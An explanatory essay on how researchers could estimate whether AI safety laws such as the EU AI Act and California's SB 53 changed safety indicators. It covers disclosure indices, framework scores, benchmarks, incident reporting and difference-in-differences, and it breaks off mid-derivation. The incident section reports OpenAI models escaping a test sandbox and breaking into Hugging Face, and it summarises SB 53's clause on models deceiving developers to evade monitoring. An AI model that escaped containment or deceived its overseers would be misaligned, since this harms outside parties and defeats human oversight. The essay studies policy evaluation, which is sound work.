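# How to tell whether a specific law changed AI safety: research designs and their limits

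## What does it take to say that a law changed AI safety?

Until 2025, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, largely decided for themselves how to test those models for dangerous abilities and how much to publish about the results. The European Union began to impose legal duties on them in August 2025. California followed in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws that start to apply in 2027. Legislators want these laws to make AI safer. Whether the laws do so is a question for causal inference, the part of statistics that distinguishes causes from coincidences. Economists and epidemiologists have worked on similar questions for decades, but usually with far more cases than the handful of leading AI companies.

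To say that a law changed AI safety, we first need a safety indicator, which is a repeated measurement of what a developer discloses, which safety practices it follows, how its models behave or what harm they do. One simple indicator is the number of companies that publish a safety framework, a document on how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. The EU duties began and California passed its law in the same year, but this timing doesn't show that the laws were responsible, because developers also had other reasons to act. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers had already pledged to publish frameworks. Several developers also announced in 2025 that new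 models had set off their early warnings for dangerous capabilities, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a threshold had been crossed, and they tightened safeguards for that reason.

### The effect as a difference between two outcomes

Saying that a law caused a change means comparing the observed value of an indicator with its counterfactual value, which is what the indicator would have been at the same time without the law. The law's effect is the observed value minus the counterfactual value.

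Suppose that 20 developers build advanced models. Before a law applies, 8 of them publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. A year later 14 do. Suppose also that without the law 12 would have done so by then, because customers had started to ask for the results. The effect of the law is 14 − 12 = 2 developers. A plain before-and-after comparison gives 14 − 8 = 6, three times too many. The error has a simple structure:

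*after − before = (after − counterfactual) + (counterfactual − before)*

In the example, the before-and-after difference of 6 is made up of the law's effect, 2, and drift, 4. Drift is the change that would have happened without the law. Treating the whole difference as the law's effect assumes that drift is zero, which is unlikely to be true in AI because models, products and company policies all change within months.

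Drift can also hide the direction of an effect. If 15 developers would have published their results without the law, its effect is −1, even though the indicator rose from 8 to 14. That could happen if a company's lawyers advised it to disclose only the legal minimum. A law can also prevent incidents while the recorded number rises. Suppose recorded incidents climb from 10 to 30 a year as more people use AI agents, but would have climbed to 45 without the law. The law then prevented 15 incidents that year.

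A confounder is something other than the law that moves the indicator and coincides with the law's timing or its coverage. The Seoul pledges are a confounder of timing, because companies were carrying them out as the EU duties arrived. Size is a confounder of coverage, because laws of this kind bind large developers, which can afford bigger safety teams with or without a law. An influence is not a confounder if it is equally strong before and after the law, and equally strong among the developers the law binds and those it does not, because it does not bias comparisons between those periods or groups.

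California either has the law in a given month or it does not, so no one can observe the counterfactual. Researchers have to estimate it from a comparison, such as places without the law, earlier periods or developers the law does not cover. The credibility of the result depends on how closely that comparison matches what would have happened. Judging the match requires knowing exactly what each law demands, from whom, and since when.

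### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model may count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) explain in *Studying AI Act Mentions* that Article 53 requires providers to draw up technical documentation, explain to companies that build on the model how to use it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free open-source models have to meet only the last two requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

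Under the Act, systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the EU can also designate models below that threshold. The Commission was reviewing the threshold when its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* appeared. Under *Article 55*, providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and track, document and report serious incidents. The risks listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, threats to fundamental rights, models that escape human control, and incidents with chemical,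 biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

A provider can show that it meets these duties by signing and following the Code of Practice, which was written for this purpose, or by other adequate means. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. The Code adds details that matter for measurement. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their safety frameworks, signatories must keep a framework, reassess it at least every twelve months, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days with a changelog.

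None of this carried a fine for the first year, because the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). These powers reach any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 fall under special transitional rules (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). A package of amendments has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models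 under the microscope*, 2026). It did not change the start dates for general-purpose models, so "the AI Act was delayed" is a misleading premise for a study of those models.

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines two tiers of developer. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The law's obligations fall mainly on large frontier developers.

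SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased models against theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. It covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carries out a cyberattack or serious crime, or escapes control. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that SB 53 does not prescribe the standards or methods in a framework but binds the company to whatever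 it has written there, which affects what researchers can measure about the law.

The other duties concern models and incidents. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, covering basics such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of third-party evaluators. Many companies were already publishing a technical document called a system card with each model, and this satisfies the requirement if it contains the same information. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the Office regular summaries of risks from internal use. The public does not see the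 incident reports or the internal-use summaries directly, but from 2027 the Office will produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. Only large frontier developers face SB 53's civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

New York and Illinois have built on California's model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk, *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments gave it the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance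 every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| Date | Law | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | Enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models apply, including those for systemic risk |
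| 29 September 2025 | SB 53 (California) | Enactment |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 | Duties and penalties apply |
| 27 March 2026 | RAISE Act (New York) | Governor signs the final version |
| July 2026 | Illinois law | Governor signs |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Commission can investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act | Takes effect |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois law | Disclosure to the state and whistleblower duties apply |
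| 1 January 2028 | Illinois law | Framework and audit duties apply |

The dates of signature matter as well as the dates of application, because companies can prepare for a law before it binds them.

Because laws overlap, any estimate of one law's effect has to state which other laws remain in force in the counterfactual. SB 53 requires a safety framework, and so does the EU's Code of Practice for its signatories. In the example of 20 developers, 14 publish test results with both laws in force. If 12 would publish with only the EU obligations, 13 with only SB 53, and 9 with neither, then SB 53 adds 2 developers when the EU obligations are already in place, and the EU obligations add 1 when SB 53 is already in place. Together they add 5, more than the sum of those two effects, because either law alone would have led some of the same developers to publish. A study that finds a small effect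 of SB 53 could therefore be right, while a reader who concludes from it that regulation achieved little could be wrong.

### Compliance, practice and risk

People who ask whether a law "worked" may mean whether developers complied with it, whether it changed what they do, or whether it lowered risk, and these questions can have different answers.

A regulator or a court can determine compliance by comparing a company's conduct with the legal text. This comparison needs no counterfactual, so it shows little about the law's effects. The California legislature found, in the opening section of SB 53, that the major developers had already made frameworks a voluntary "industry best practice", though not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. A company whose existing framework and system cards met the new requirements could comply fully on 1 January 2026 without changing anything.

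Explicit references to a law are even weaker evidence. Mojica-Hanke and her co-authors searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for mentions of the AI Act up to the beginning of September 2026, a month after fines became possible. They found little more than 1,500 genuine mentions in English among more than four million repository cards, one million discussions and 73 million changes to repositories. Statements about compliance mostly assigned responsibility and rarely explained how anybody had met a requirement. These results are useful for describing how developers on the platform talk about the Act, but not for measuring how many changed their behaviour. A developer can publish a training-data summary without naming the Act, and naming it doesn't mean the developer did anything else.

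A law changed a company's practice only if the company did something that it would not have done without the law. A company can comply with a law and still change its commitments for the worse. SB 53 leaves the content of a framework to the developer, so a company may loosen its commitments, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and stay within the law throughout. Loosening is common. In the revisions that Zhu traced, on both sides of the law's start date, 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. These figures cover only written promises, though, and a company may test its models just as thoroughly after it deletes the promise to do so.

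Risk is the chance of harm and its severity. Reducing it is the purpose of the laws, but it is the hardest of the three to observe. Better testing lowers risk only if someone acts on the results. More capable models can raise risk faster than an effective law lowers it. And the disasters that SB 53 is meant to prevent are so rare that we can learn almost nothing by counting them. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe were 2 percent a year and a law halved it. The chance of three years without a catastrophe would be about 94 percent without the law and 97 percent with it, so three such years would hardly help us tell whether the law had halved the risk or done nothing.

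Researchers therefore fall back on measures such as how models behave in tests. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' safety over several turns of interaction, found no clear relationship between a region's regulatory preparedness and the safety of its agents. On this evidence, Europe's strict rules did not come with reliably safer models. But the benchmark compares levels of safety between regions, not changes over time, so it can't show what effect the AI Act had. European models might have done worse without the Act. The benchmark also appeared in May 2026, before the Commission could fine anyone under the Act.

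### Has anyone measured an effect?

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that it was too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements would affect developers' risk management or risk outcomes. This was reasonable, since SB 53 had been in force for about a month and the EU obligations were not backed by fines. They also observed that outside checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks were limited, because most frameworks were recent, public information was scarce and standardised external audits did not exist. The frameworks will build up a longer record over time, but that alone will not make more information public, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away.

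As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a causal estimate of how the EU obligations or SB 53 affected any safety indicator, though a working paper in law or economics may have gone unnoticed. The closest known result is a before-and-after comparison with real numbers, a by-product of Zhu's study that Zhu explicitly declines to interpret causally.

Zhu compared successive public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked each material change against the developer's own account of the revision. The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that this account fails to identify. On the stricter of two readings, an account identifies a change only if it makes clear both what changed and in which direction. On that reading, 64 percent of material changes were silent. The rate was 60 percent (92 of 153 changes) before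 1 January 2026, when SB 53's duty to publish a justification took effect, and 67 percent (160 of 239) from then on. These figures may be somewhat imprecise, because language models did much of the coding under Zhu's supervision and no second person coded independently.

The figures cannot show that SB 53 made developers less open about their revisions, because there are few revisions and the ones before and after the date come from different sets of companies. The three earlier revisions are from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the five later ones are from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Naver. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48. Pooling the two companies' changes gives 61 percent before and 63 percent after, so most of the seven-point rise comes from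 the change in which companies are included.

The split also leaves out some of the most and least transparent revisions. Anthropic published several updates with every textual change marked, at least one of them after SB 53 took effect, so their silent revision rate is zero by definition. xAI made 44 material changes to its framework between December 2025 and June 2026 and published no account of them, so no rate could be calculated. These two kinds of revision would shift the comparison in opposite directions if they were included.

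Even a clean seven-point rise in the silent revision rate would not show what would have happened without SB 53. Companies might have disclosed even less about their 2026 revisions without a duty to justify them, in which case the law helped even though the indicator got worse. In the same documents, split at the same date, the share of changes that weakened a commitment improved, falling from 78 to 72 percent. Citing that fall to praise SB 53 would be as unjustified as citing the silent revision rate to criticize it.

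## Which safety indicators exist, and what do they measure?

Safety indicators differ in how close they are to actual harm. Disclosure, which is what a developer tells the public about its models, is the furthest away. Practice, which covers the tests, safeguards and decision rules a company actually uses, is closer, and model behaviour under test is closer still. Incidents, in which a model has already done damage or escaped control, are the closest. Laws such as SB 53 act most directly on disclosure, which is also the easiest to measure, so researchers are most likely to find an effect on the indicator that is least informative about safety.

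Several outside groups publish comparable scores for many developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an index run by university researchers, scores companies on how much they reveal about their general-purpose models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores what twelve companies promise in their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a panel of experts to grade companies on a wider range of topics, from testing to whistleblower protection. Public benchmarks measure model behaviour by putting the same questions to every model. Information about incidents comes almost entirely from press reports and companies' own announcements, though SB 53 has created an official count.

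| Indicator | Who measures it | How often | Developers covered | Baseline from before the laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Transparency Index) | University researchers | Editions in 2023, 2024 and 2025 | 13 in 2025 | Yes, but the questions changed |
| Written commitments (framework scores) | SaferAI, a research non-profit | Occasional updates | 12 | For some companies |
| Mainly practice (AI Safety Index) | Expert panel | Twice a year | 9 | Yes, with fewer indicators |
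| Model behaviour under test | Universities and non-profits | As new models appear | Varies | Yes, and old models can often still take new tests |
| Incidents (SB 53 reports) | California's Office of Emergency Services | Yearly totals from 2027 | All frontier developers | No |

### Disclosure

The Transparency Index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company's score is the number it satisfies. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. Two researchers independently judged each company on each indicator and agreed in 89 percent of cases. The companies then saw their scores and could add to or correct the record. By the end of this review, the average score had risen by almost ten points.

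Ten points is a lot compared with what SB 53 could add to the total. Only a handful of the 100 indicators cover anything like the risk summaries that the law requires. If the law led a company to satisfy five more of them, its score would rise by five points, but a company could gain ten by answering the researchers' emails more carefully. Individual indicators are therefore more useful here than the total. In 2025, four of the 13 companies evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results at release, and seven disclosed thresholds for deciding when a risk is too high. A researcher studying SB 53 could track those two indicators and ignore unrelated ones, such as how much water a company used in training.

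The index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues read the latest fall as a decline in transparency, but they also list changes to the indicators and to the companies scored. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were reworked and nine stayed the same. Some became harder to satisfy. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, but now it has to list the capabilities that it specifically trained for after the main training run. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index, with an average score of about 22, and five companies from the 2024 edition dropped out.

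The source of the information also changed. In 2024 every company wrote its own report for the researchers. In 2025 only seven did, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. The researchers' reports scored about half as high as the companies' reports, mainly because a company can reveal things that outsiders can't find. Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive. On six items that any outsider can check, such as whether a company released its model's weights, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5, which is much less than a twofold difference.

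A difference between two editions therefore has two parts:

*new score − old score = (new conduct under new rules − old conduct under new rules) + (old conduct under new rules − old conduct under old rules)*

"Rules" here covers the questions, the choice of companies and the way of collecting information. Only the first bracket is a change in what companies disclose. To isolate it, someone would have to score the companies' 2024 conduct by the 2025 rules, which nobody appears to have done. If the average under those rules were 38, disclosure would have improved by three points even though the published average fell by 17.

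The published figures allow a rough check. Nine companies appear in both editions. Wan and her co-authors give the exact change for eight of them, which lost about 6 points on average. The ninth, AI21 Labs, fell slightly. If we also leave out Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, the remaining six companies lost less than one point on average. So most of the headline fall disappears once we hold the companies and the source of information constant.

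This doesn't prove that disclosure held steady. The questions still differ, and the average of the six combines a 31-point gain at IBM with a 29-point loss at Meta. Leaving out Mistral, which lost 37 points, may also remove a real drop in transparency from the data, because declining to write a report is itself a way of being less transparent. Disclosure also clearly fell on particular items. For example, OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

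The rise from 2023 to 2024 has a similar problem. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, and the companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average in response. This request, rather than any law, caused much of the improvement.

These changes would cancel out in a comparison between companies that a law binds and companies that it does not only if the new rules lowered both groups' scores by the same number of points. There is no reason to expect that, because the scores depend so much on who writes the report. The 2025 edition could still serve as a baseline if later editions keep its rules. The companies and researchers prepared the reports in May and June 2025, shortly before the EU duties applied, although corrections came in until September. Wan's team judged that the EU's Code of Practice had not yet affected how much companies disclosed.

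### Practice

Outsiders rarely see what happens inside a company, so they measure its practices through documents. Working at SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A framework gets between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, and a firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

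Total scores range from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A framework that combined the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54 percent, so a law could still raise scores considerably. But the scores measure what companies promise, which can differ from what they do. For example, xAI had committed to sharing test results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually reports them. The criteria also don't measure the quality of a promised process, so a company can score well for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold far too high.

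A law could even push these scores and actual practice in opposite directions. Since SB 53 holds a company to its own framework, a cautious one has a reason to replace "we will" with "we may" and carry on exactly as before. Its score would then fall although its models were no less safe. (Zhu's silent revision rate captures something else again, namely how openly companies report such edits.)

The framework scores are attractive for causal research because SaferAI intends to keep the method fixed. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents, so they are not comparable with the current ones, which cover only frameworks. SaferAI updated its ratings as recently as July 2026, half a year after SB 53 began to apply, so it may be possible to compare scores from before and after the law using the same method.

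A researcher also has to choose which document to score. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 applied. Stelling and her co-authors scored the company's older policy, from May 2025, because it was more comprehensive. That was sensible for comparing companies, but if a law leads a company to write a new compliance document, scores for its older policy won't reflect the effect. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24 percent, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the scoring.

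The fourth edition of the AI Safety Index, from July 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, preparation for existential risks, governance, and information sharing. Seven experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade for each domain in their field, deciding for themselves how much each indicator counts. A company's overall grade is its average across domains. Overall grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

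This index has changed less between editions than the Transparency Index. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on serious incidents and on military use. If it has published two editions a year, the first two came out before the EU duties applied. But the grades still depend on which companies supply information. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. xAI did not answer, for the first time since the first edition, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The grades don't show how much of that fall comes from worse practice rather than missing answers.

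The AI Safety Index is also not fully independent of the framework scores. For its domain on safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but had its own panel do the grading. If both measures improved after SB 53, that would be weaker evidence than improvements in two independent measures.

### Scores that contain the law

A more basic fault of some indicators is that the law is part of what they measure. One of the ten information-sharing indicators in the AI Safety Index is whether a company has signed the EU's Code of Practice. If a researcher found that companies' grades rose after the EU introduced the Code, part of that rise would have been certain in advance. No company could have signed the Code if the EU had not created it, so the counterfactual value of this indicator is zero for every company, and its "effect" is just the number of signatures.

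A good way to spot the problem is to ask whether a company could have earned the point without the law. It could not have done so for signing the Code, but it could have for publishing details of its training data. Wan and colleagues matched their data indicators to the EU's template for training-data summaries, and they expect the legal duty to raise scores from 2026 onwards. Looking for that rise is legitimate because companies can satisfy these indicators without being forced to, as IBM did for all of them in the 2025 edition. However, the result would show only whether companies publish what the law tells them to publish, and a higher total would not show that the EU had made them more open about anything else.

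Another indicator in the AI Safety Index covers a company's commitments and track record on reporting serious incidents to governments. It is harder to classify because a company could report voluntarily, but SB 53 and the EU rules now require it, so some of the credit goes to companies for obeying the law. If reviewers weighted all indicators equally, which they need not do, this indicator and the one on the Code would together make up a fifth of the information-sharing grade and a thirtieth of the overall grade. That is too little to decide the ranking, and Mistral signed the Code in full and still came last. But a researcher studying a new transparency law is looking for small changes, and the index's built-in gain for companies the law covers could easily be as large as the effect being studied.

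The remedy is to remove the contaminated items before making comparisons. This is easy with the Transparency Index because its scores are sums of yes-or-no answers. In the AI Safety Index, each reviewer gives a single grade for a whole domain, so nobody can remove the signature's effect from the grade.

The law can also influence the reviewers' standards. For the 2026 edition, the institute gave its panel summaries of the relevant parts of SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws, and the EU's Code, as background rather than grading criteria. A reviewer who reads that California now requires a published framework might give less credit for having one, or might treat the legal minimum as good enough. Either reaction would change the grades even if companies did nothing differently.

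### Model behaviour under test

Tests of the models themselves largely avoid this circularity, because a signature doesn't help a model pass. The AI Safety Index draws on several public benchmarks. Stanford's HELM Safety tests fairness and resistance to harmful behaviour, among other things, and its AIR-Bench covers risks that appear in government regulations and company policies. TrustLLM is a broader test of trustworthiness, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has tests that measure honesty under pressure and resistance to misuse.

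Researchers can also use behaviour tests to fill in a missing baseline, by running a current test on a model from 2024 if it is still available. This works best for models whose weights are public, since a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. Researchers cannot do the same with a questionnaire written in 2026, because they cannot survey a company as it was in 2024.

The results are hard to interpret. Newer models differ from older ones in capability as well as safety, which complicates comparisons between them. Developers may also train their models on material that resembles the tests. None of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions it used to test capabilities, and safety questions may overlap with it too. Developers also run their own risk tests, some on more dangerous abilities, but outsiders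 can seldom repeat them. Of the 13 companies, only IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce its risk evaluation.

The Future of Life Institute treats benchmark results as a minimum check on safety, because they leave out outcomes such as self-harm after conversations with chatbots. Public benchmarks also mostly cover released models. Some of the most worrying behaviour occurs inside the company before release, and the public may learn of it only if it leads to an incident.

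### Incidents

Incidents are what people most want to prevent, but official counts of them depend on what the law counts. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals the weights of a frontier model without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes reality and causes harm.
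- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out does not count.

Only the clause on deception can apply when nobody has come to harm. Everything else requires an injury, a death or a catastrophe.

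An event in July 2026 showed how much this leaves out. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not yet released at least one of the models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* calls it one of the first publicly disclosed cases of frontier models autonomously attacking another company. Yet California held that it did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

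KQED's two reasons are that the law covers only incidents with injuries, deaths or catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first is stronger, although it overlooks the deception clause. The exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests. It applies only to the deception clause and covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. A similar escape in which models clearly deceived their developer might therefore be reportable, even if it happened during a hacking test and hurt no one. Such small differences will affect the count of reported incidents.

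In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the intrusion, blaming a lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). An event serious enough for the state to sue over therefore may not appear in the state's own incident statistics. It would be a mistake to take a low count of SB 53 reports as a sign of safety.

A high count would be no easier to interpret. A reporting duty can raise the number of recorded incidents even if no more of them happen. The definition of a reportable incident may also change. After the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). If legislators widen the definition to include escapes without injuries, the number of reports will probably rise for that reason alone. The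 official count would then have the same fault as the Transparency Index, because its rules would differ from one year to the next.

The official data will also be hard to use because California will publish only anonymised yearly totals. Researchers won't be able to tell from the totals which developers had incidents, so they can't compare large developers with small ones or check whether a single company accounts for a rise. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. It also says that California still has to secure sufficient reporting of serious incidents to the government.

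Public announcements are the alternative, but they depend on companies' willingness to admit failures. When KQED covered the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping containment. The other developers may have had no such failures, or they may not have disclosed them. A count based on announcements would make OpenAI and Anthropic look like the most dangerous developers.

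## Can places with and without a law be compared when models are released worldwide?

Once researchers have an indicator, they need to estimate its counterfactual value, and the obvious place to look is somewhere without the law. If California has a law and Texas doesn't, Texas may show what would have happened in California. The two states will rarely start from the same level, so researchers usually compare changes. They call this method difference-in-differences:

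*estimate = (after − before, where the law applies) − (after − before, in the comparison group)*

Suppose a state requires its hospitals to have a person check medical notes written by AI, and errors fall from 40 to 25 per 1,000 notes. In a neighbouring state without the law, they fall from 38 to 31 because the software has improved. The estimated effect of the law is (25 − 40) − (31 − 38) = −15 + 7 = −8. By this estimate, the law prevented 8 errors per 1,000 notes, and better software prevented the other 7.

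This reading assumes parallel trends, meaning that errors in both states would have changed by the same amount without the law. If hospitals in the first state had just bought newer software that would have cut errors by 10 anyway, the law's effect was only −5. The reading also assumes no spillover, meaning that the law doesn't affect the comparison group. Suppose a hospital chain with branches in both states introduced the checks everywhere, and this explains 3 of the 7 errors that disappeared in the neighbouring state. Drift was then only −4, and the law's effect was −11.

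Both problems fit into one line:

*estimate = effect + (drift where the law applies − drift in the comparison group) − spillover*

*Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) derives this subtraction formally and includes a term for places with the law that affect each other, as California and New York might. Researchers can partly check for parallel trends by seeing whether outcomes in the two groups moved together before the law. Data from before the law can't reveal spillover, because spillover begins only when companies start responding to the law.

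### A law whose effects stay mostly local

Comparing places with and without a law works best if both the law and the harm stay in one place. US state laws on data breaches come fairly close to this. They require organisations that lose personal data to tell the people affected, so that they can, for example, close an account before a thief uses it. California's law dates from 2003, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009.

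Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used the different adoption dates to estimate the laws' effect. They took the identity thefts that victims in each state reported to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, from 2002 to 2009, and compared changes in states that adopted a law with changes over the same period in states that did not. Their model controlled for permanent differences between states, nationwide changes, and factors such as income and unemployment. They concluded that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

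A prepublication version of the paper uses 800 observations, one for each of the 50 states in each of 16 half-year periods, and gives an estimate of 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8. Romanosky and colleagues also checked whether states with more identity theft had passed laws sooner, which would have made parallel trends less plausible, and found no such pattern. The dates the laws passed seem to have depended largely on the legislative calendar and on chance.

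The estimate relies on victims' complaints, and a letter about a breach may prompt people to complain who otherwise would not. It also depends on how thefts are measured. The estimated fall is about 4 percent and only marginally significant when the outcome is thefts per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of total thefts.

The size of the effect is also a little surprising. The earlier version measures all reported identity theft, whatever its cause. If breaches cause 35 percent of it, the top of the range that Romanosky and his co-authors cite, a 5.7 percent fall overall means that thefts from breaches fell by about 16 percent. That is a lot to expect from a letter, given that fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint used the free credit monitoring they were offered.

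Spillover is a more basic problem, and it affects one of the laws' two possible benefits more than the other. The law that applies depends on where the customer lives, so a retailer in Oregon that loses Californians' data must notify them under California's law. The precautions people take after being notified therefore occur in the state with the law, and difference-in-differences can detect them. But the laws are also supposed to push companies to improve their security. A retailer that does so protects its customers in every state, so comparing states subtracts much of that benefit.

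Two facts suggest that spillover was limited here. Many breaches happen at schools, hospitals and state agencies, which mostly hold data on residents of a single state. If companies had raised their standards nationwide in response to the first laws, later laws should have had less effect, but Romanosky's team found no significant sign that they did.

Even with 50 states and years of data, later studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether the laws work. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used a method called synthetic control, which compared each state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before its law. The basic duty to notify consumers reduced reports of identity theft by about 5.6 percent, and a duty to notify the state's attorney general reduced them by nearly 10 percent. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State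 Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, or in the later misuse of data. They suggest that inconsistent standards and poor public information may explain why.

### When the law reaches the comparison group

The second assumption fails much more severely for frontier AI. A developer usually trains one model, tests it and then offers it in many countries. SB 53 places its duties on the developer, wherever the customers are. If the law leads a company to test a model more carefully before release, users in Texas get the same better-tested model as users in California.

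Let *T* be the law's effect in the place that has it, and *s* the share of that effect that also reaches the comparison group. If trends are parallel, then:

*estimate = T − sT = (1 − s)T*

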